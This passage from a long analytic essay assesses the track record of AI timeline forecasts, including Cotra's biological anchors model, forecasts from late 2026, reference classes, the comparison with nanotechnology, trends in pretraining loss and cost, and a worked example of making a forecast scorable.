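| All of Epoch's measurements | 10.7× a year | 12 |

The full model gave a later date than the first row, partly because Cotra expected budgets to grow more slowly after a while.

The 68% in the second row comes from the main study that Cotra used. The study measured how many calculations later systems needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that the number halved every 16 months. Cotra lowered the rate because she thought progress on a broad task would be slower than on one narrow test. She acknowledged spending less time on this part of her model than on any other. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Using the study's rate unchanged would have reduced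 her error but not eliminated it.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, extended the model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch's numbers and got 2030.

Alexander considers this encouraging, since correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that people now find sensible. This supports the model less than it seems to, because transformative AI has not arrived and the corrected model can only be compared with other forecasts. Reviewers who know which answer now looks right will also naturally look for errors whose correction leads to it. And a modeller with many uncertain inputs may keep adjusting them until the date seems reasonable to colleagues. Alexander doubts this happened, because Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and so had little to choose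 from. But in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040 after several changes that had little to do with her estimate of algorithmic progress, so the model could have produced earlier dates.

Critics noticed some of the weak points at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned the thin evidence for algorithmic progress, though mainly to attack a different assumption. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for uncertain growth rates, which made the final range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now at the centre of the debate.

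Yudkowsky expected Cotra's whole method to fail because researchers would find a different approach to AI before 2050. Deep learning is still the leading approach, so his reason has not held up, but his conclusion that 2050 was too late looks more accurate than Cotra's.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended the model as a way to set limits on when transformative AI would arrive. If it arrives around 2030, the early limit will have been less reliable than the late one.

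### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters now disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their respondents gave it a 50% chance by about 2040–2050. Grace and colleagues used the same term for unaided machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder. Their respondents gave that a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

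Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Together, these respondents gave an even chance of this by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so this date should be close to the one for tasks, but it was almost seventy years later, and the researchers could not explain the gap. Both questions asked about feasibility, though some respondents may have been thinking of adoption. Careful readers also confuse the definitions. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly attaches Müller and Bostrom's easier definition to the numbers from Grace and colleagues.

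The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They define its arrival as the point when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

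The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median for the automation of coding to late 2029. In April he brought it forward to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August.

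The jump in November followed a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one the group now inferred. Revising the forecast was better than defending it, but the surprise suggests that the August forecasts were too confident.

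The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from the published report. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and asked for far more and better evidence. Her forecast six years earlier had centred on the 2050s.

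Others also moved their forecasts earlier, but by less. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast very little. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In November 2026 he gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. His 2011 forecast is one of the few long-range AI forecasts with a stated probability whose target date is near.

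The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Without that assumption, the dates would be later.

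| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
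| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

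Definitions explain only part of this spread. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could well beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks more than twenty years before the panel's median date for beating professionals at the 90th percentile, even though the first milestone sounds at least as hard. The panel's milestone is stricter in one respect, because it covers "every" occupation and a single one that proved hard to automate would delay it. That could explain some years of the difference, but it could hardly explain twenty.

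Timing may explain part of the rest, because the panel answered before the Millennium problems were solved and before METR's report. The experts also disagreed a great deal, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half the variation in its forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Summaries of the panel's forecasts can also be inaccurate. *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert gave a 23% probability of "rapid" progress by 2030. The organisers corrected this after a reader pointed out that the panel had been asked what share of its own members would choose that description in 2030.

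The panel predicted slower progress than occurred on most of the AI questions that have come due, while the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The group's new forecast can be scored before the panel's, since its most likely year ends in December 2027.

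## What does the record imply for predicting AI?

Sceptics and believers in powerful AI can both cite real evidence, but their conclusions depend heavily on which old forecasts they compare AI with and which curve they extend. Sceptics often point to the Moon bases and molecular factories that were predicted but never built. Believers point to computing, where forecasters did well, or to AI's steep improvement curves.

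### Which past forecasts resemble forecasts about AI?

The simplest sceptical argument is that forecasts of transformative AI will probably fail because they are grand visions of technology, and most such visions have failed.

The trouble is that the same forecasts also belong to groups with better records. Albright's judges passed about 45% of all the innovations in *The Year 2000*, but about 80% of those in computing and communication. A reference class gives only a starting probability, which evidence about the particular forecast should then change. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

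$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the forecast is right})}{P(\text{evidence if it is wrong})}$$

Suppose a laboratory shows a prototype that is three times as likely to appear if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. The table gives the updated probability that the forecast is right for four starting probabilities, both for this evidence and for evidence that is three times as likely if the forecast is wrong.

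| Reference class | Hit rate | With 3:1 evidence in favour | With 3:1 evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's predictions, as Luu graded them | 7% | 18% | 2% |
| Technology forecasts in Mullins's study | 37% | 64% | 16% |
| All innovations in *The Year 2000* | 45% | 71% | 21% |
| Computing and communication in *The Year 2000* | 80% | 92% | 57% |

The graders used different rules, so only the last two rows are properly comparable. The odds differ by a factor of about five between those rows, which is a bigger difference than the prototype makes. Two people who agree about everything happening in AI laboratories could still disagree widely about the odds if only one of them classes AI as computing.

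AI is computing, but many AI forecasts are only partly about computing. A claim that a given AI ability will be much cheaper in 2030 closely resembles the successful forecasts from 1967. If a claim says that AI will design a new material and that manufacturers will be selling it by 2035, the part about manufacturers resembles the forecasts about vehicles and weapons. If the design has an 80% chance, and manufacture has a 45% chance once the design exists, the whole claim has a 36% chance. Long scenarios contain many such steps, and readers who accept each step as likely can easily overestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

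Some sceptics choose a much narrower class, past forecasts of human-level AI, and every such forecast whose date has passed was wrong. But the expired forecasts of any technology are all wrong until it exists, as they were for the powered aeroplane in November 1903, so these failures don't count against AI. A long period of serious effort without progress would, but AI has made a great deal of progress.

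A sceptic who picks the right reference class may still correct a forecast in the wrong direction. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, so lowering that probability further because of the poor record of technological visions would have made their forecast worse.

### Is AI like nanotechnology in 2000?

The language used to promote AI is similar to that used for nanotechnology. When President Clinton announced the American nanotechnology programme, he promised devices that would "translate foreign languages as fast as you can talk", according to the essay *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*. Gizmodo compares a speech about nanotechnology by the investor Steve Jurvetson with an essay about AI by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both men promised a new phase of Moore's law.

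The fears are similar too. In the essay *Techno-pipe dreams*, Ball recalls that AI seemed to be making little progress at the end of the 1990s, and people attached their visions of utopia and catastrophe to nanotechnology instead. Ball likens fears of grey goo then to fears of superintelligent AI now. Some of the same people promoted both technologies. Bill Joy, who raised the alarm about nanotechnology in 2000, had heard from Ray Kurzweil that it might let people merge with machines and live forever.

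These parallels show that people talk about new technologies in similar ways. They are poor evidence about whether the technologies will work, and the two cases differ a lot on that question.

| | Nanotechnology in 2000 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Factories that build products molecule by molecule | Machines that outdo people at all intellectual work |
| Closest working example | Microscopes that could move single atoms | Systems that write software and prove major theorems |
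| Measured progress towards the promise | None | Benchmark scores, cost, prediction error |
| Money | About $500 million of public funding to start the programme | Over $100 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic |

An argument that AI will fade because nanotechnology faded is therefore weak. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* argues that nanotechnology succeeded after the picture used to sell it had failed. Chemists learned to grow quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size, and television makers now use them in screens. Fatty particles about 100 nanometres across carry the RNA in Covid-19 vaccines. Neither product needs an assembler, and their makers can sell them without using the word "nanotechnology". The essay also counts computer chips as a success of nanotechnology. That is generous, because chip makers had been shrinking transistors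 for decades before the programme began.

Clinton's promise about translation also came true, but by a different route. Phones can now translate speech because researchers built better AI language software.

The essay doubts that AI could survive a similar disappointment as easily as nanotechnology did. Nanotechnology researchers could drop the picture of tiny robots and carry on with their chemistry, but a chatbot that converses like a person is both the popular picture of AI and the product itself. This argument is less convincing, because people have stopped thinking of some AI products as AI before. As Gizmodo points out, the original spellchecker came out of Stanford's AI laboratory in 1971, and hardly anyone who uses one today thinks of it as AI.

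The essay's argument about money is stronger. The American programme has spent a little over $45 billion since 2001, at a steady pace that could continue despite slow results. Investment in AI is at least ten times as large and mostly private. The essay predicts a "violent repricing event" if investors stop believing in general AI. That would matter for forecasts because nearly all of them assume that companies will keep buying more computing power. Drexler's dates failed partly because nobody paid for the next step towards an assembler, and AI dates that depend on growing budgets could fail for the same reason.

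### Is a mediocre record good enough?

Holden Karnofsky examined the record of old futurists because critics had dismissed his claim that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. After seeing the scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, he reasoned that AI forecasts might be as good as Asimov's, with about half of the hard ones right, or as bad as Heinlein's. He thought the AI forecasts deserved to be taken seriously because they might match Asimov's and because people had put far more work into them than the three writers had put into theirs.

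This conclusion is modest and fair. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But the hit rate for hundreds of separate predictions isn't the probability that a particular one will come true. Forecasts of AI that surpasses people at everything range from the next few years to the next century, so they can't all have a 50% chance of being right. Karnofsky's claim about the century is also a claim about what AI will do to society, and the three writers' hit rates on questions outside pure technology were only 19–40%.

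High stakes cannot fill this gap. Anyone can make a vision look worth pursuing by assuming a small chance of an enormous benefit, as in the *Works in Progress* calculation for nanotechnology. The probability has to come from evidence about the technology itself.

Dan Luu draws the opposite lesson. He thinks people who now make predictions ten to fifty years ahead use the same methods that Kurzweil and the other futurists he graded used unsuccessfully. They extend exponential growth, assume progress will speed up further progress, round uncertain figures in the convenient direction, and know too little about the fields they discuss.

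If "extending exponential growth" means extending a measured series, the record doesn't support him. That method had the highest hit rate in Mullins's study, and it predicted the cost of energy technologies better than experts did. When Kurzweil predicted a rapid rise in life expectancy, he instead began from an inflated figure and assumed that the gain would grow.

Luu's example from computing is more useful. Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow faster than exponentially, partly because chip makers were then advancing faster than their published roadmap. Luu, who followed the industry at the time, remembers that engineers expected this pace to be temporary and knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. The performance trend did not yet show a slowdown, but people who understood its causes knew one was coming, and lecturers even covered it in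 undergraduate classes.

By that standard, Luu's criticism fits only some AI forecasts. Ajeya Cotra set out every input to her biological anchors model, so a reviewer could later replace them one at a time. Her largest error made the forecast too slow, whereas rounding figures up to get an exciting answer would have made it too fast. The criticism applies better to forecasts in which AI improves itself without obstacles, because the forecaster has no past data on self-improving AI to extrapolate from and has to assume how strong the effect will be.

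### How far can measured trends be extended?

AI now has the kind of data that made computing predictable. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five benchmarks. Prices fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They estimate that this is six times as fast as the fall in computing costs and 18 times as fast as the fall in lithium battery costs. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

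The average rate doesn't show that the price of reaching a given AI score falls more slowly over time. When AI first reaches the score, the price falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Extending the initial rate for two years gives a fall of about 5,600-fold. If the rate instead slows evenly on a logarithmic scale, the fall is about 350-fold, so the simple extrapolation overstates it by a factor of 16.

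The trend also can't predict when AI will first do something new, because each series starts only after some model has reached the score. Meanwhile, the cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Falling prices may also partly reflect subsidies, as a reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, since AI companies have sold some services at a loss.

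Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring the frontier. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then test it on text that they kept out of training. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

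This loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, both measured on the company's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability these models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A later model began to produce major mathematical results at a loss of about 0.76, or 47% by the same conversion.

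Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take four and a half years, but at the later rate it takes less than eight months.

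Assuming that the new pace will last would be just as risky. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. On LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly proposed in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If that is right, part of the acceleration is catching up, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. That average is a drop of roughly 0.06 a year, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026.

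The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend line. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old pace, a little over one year at the average pace, and five months at the new pace.

The bend may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which can shift the measured loss, but that change came nearly two years before the bend.

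Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of a model's ability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. This can greatly improve the model while leaving its pretraining loss unchanged. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this drawback in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

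| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss fell by only 0.002, about one month's progress at the old pace, while the capability index rose by 22 points. Anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped.

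The rate of progress in AI capabilities can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the later data, then repeated this after adding each new observation. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, apparently when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure, a test of unusual programming tasks with few attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

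Several of the accelerating curves predicted about equally well. One of the eight candidates reaches infinity on a particular date, while others only steepen, so their forecasts can be similar for the next few months but very different over ten years. In its main test, Epoch AI checked forecasts only six months ahead. That is sensible with so short a data series, but it can't show that any of the curves is reliable over a long range.

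The best-known AI trend has also become hard to measure. METR estimates how long a programming task can be, in hours of human work, before AI fails at it half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first two figures imply a doubling about every five months, which would give roughly six and a half hours by February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is well above that, but its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours includes the old trend, so it isn't clear evidence of acceleration. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was.

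Measured trends are therefore a good baseline for forecasting AI over the next year or so, and better than most people's intuition. Beyond that, forecasters need a reason to think that whatever drives the trend will continue. Forecasters who extended the slow trend in pretraining loss in 2025 were wrong within months, and extending the steep trend may also prove wrong.

### Why doesn't capability settle the consequences?

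Some people forecast AI's effects directly from what a system can do. Software is a good place to test this inference because AI is already very capable at programming and is widely used for it.

Benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness even in programming. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain.

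More code doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress, either. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a METR note that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, but METR later estimated that the company's overall pace of progress had only about doubled. The comparison periods differ, and lines of code are a crude measure of work, but progress evidently rose much less than code output.

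A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share *s* of a job is work that AI makes *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If programming takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Many other jobs have a part that AI doesn't speed up, such as meeting a patient or getting a permit.

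The same formula shows why the effects may not stay small. If AI can do 95% of a project eight times as fast, the whole project is finished 5.9 times as fast. Most of that gain comes late, when AI takes over the last slow parts. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on national output or employment by 2026, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate linearly from that record.

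Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests that the slow parts are still substantial. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares forecasts of the length of task AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use it. Naam finds that the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, and messy real tasks may still become easy for AI, only later than tidy ones. For now, though, a forecast based on benchmarks is likely to be too early about when AI can do real work.

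Forecasters have also been too cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. A forecaster can overestimate how well AI handles ordinary work and still underestimate its effect on AI research.

### Which parts of AI scenarios come from older visions?

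Many scenarios about advanced AI end with the same marvels and disasters as the nanotechnology books of the 1980s and 1990s. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) reviews a book by the science writer Adam Becker that begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality. Richard Jones, the critic of Drexler's machines, reviewed the same book in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. Jones, who spoke at a "Foresight Vision Weekend" in 2005, agrees with Becker that some of the richest men in technology hold beliefs that are "frankly unhinged".

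Old ideas can still be right. Drexler proposed in 1981 that chemists should learn to design proteins, and they did. When assessing an old idea, it is useful to ask whether anyone has worked it out again from present evidence or people have only repeated it.

The idea that AI will speed up its own development no longer depends on the early writers who proposed it, because researchers can now estimate the effect. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Neither had any measurements. Researchers can now compare the pace of AI progress with and without AI's help, as METR did at Anthropic. Their estimates are still rough, and how far the process can go is unknown.

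Yudkowsky's scenario of "diamondoid bacteria" adds no new evidence that molecular machines would work, and Jones's physical objections to them remain unresolved. Perhaps a superintelligence would solve these problems, but a supporter could say the same about any machine that doesn't break a known law of physics.

Radical life extension is also mostly carried over from earlier forecasts. Kurzweil once expected molecular machines to provide it and now relies more on AI. AI may well help find new drugs, but that would not be enough to support a forecast that people will stop ageing.

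Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence when they draw on the same sources. If ten writers expect superintelligence to bring nanorobots and immortality because they all read *Engines of Creation* or Kurzweil, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

### Rewriting an AI forecast so that it can be scored

In OpenAI's article on pretraining loss, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described how AI began solving open problems in mathematics one after another, then wrote that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining. Many people have since repeated this forecast.

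Nothing could prove this claim wrong as it is written. "Could conceivably" allows any outcome, "as soon as" sets no deadline, and nobody has said how many advances count as an avalanche. The version below keeps the meaning as far as possible.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Date | 31 December 2027 |
| Criterion | OpenAI has trained a model that matches the pretraining loss of its best model of 31 December 2026, using at most one-tenth as many calculations |
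| Probability | 15% |
| Baseline | Methods improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI measured in the past; the chance of a sharp break is one in four |
| Revision rule | Change the probability on 1 July 2027 according to the improvement by then |

The criterion counts calculations because loss also falls when a company buys more chips, which would not be an advance in method. Another reason is that loss can't fall to zero, since some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how close today's models are to the limit. Both models must be tested on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. OpenAI would have to publish the two figures by 31 March 2028 and let an outside evaluator check them. If it publishes nothing, the forecast counts as wrong.

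If the past trend continues, the improvement will be threefold and the criterion won't be met, but trends sometimes break. OpenAI's loss series sped up sharply once in about four years, which suggests very roughly a one-in-four chance in any given year. The 15% probability is lower than that because a tenfold improvement is a demanding threshold and the 2026 break was probably due in large part to delayed research. It isn't lower still because OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Another forecaster could reasonably choose 5% or 30%.

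The revision rule stops the forecaster from deciding afterwards what the evidence meant. Steady progress towards a tenfold improvement would give about a 3.2-fold improvement by mid-year, while the old trend would give about a 1.7-fold one.

| Improvement by 1 July 2027 | Chance of this result | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold or more | 15% | 60% |
| Between 1.7-fold and 3.2-fold | 35% | 13% |
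| Less than 1.7-fold | 50% | 3% |

The three revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each revision is, average 15%, the same as the original forecast. The average has to match because a forecaster who expected to raise the figure in July should raise it now.

If the improvement falls short, the forecast's Brier score is 0.02, against 0.06 for the one-in-four baseline (lower is better). If the avalanche comes, the forecast scores 0.72 and the baseline scores better, at 0.56. Either way, the forecast is scored on its date and stays on the record, though anyone who still expects the avalanche in 2028 can make a new one.
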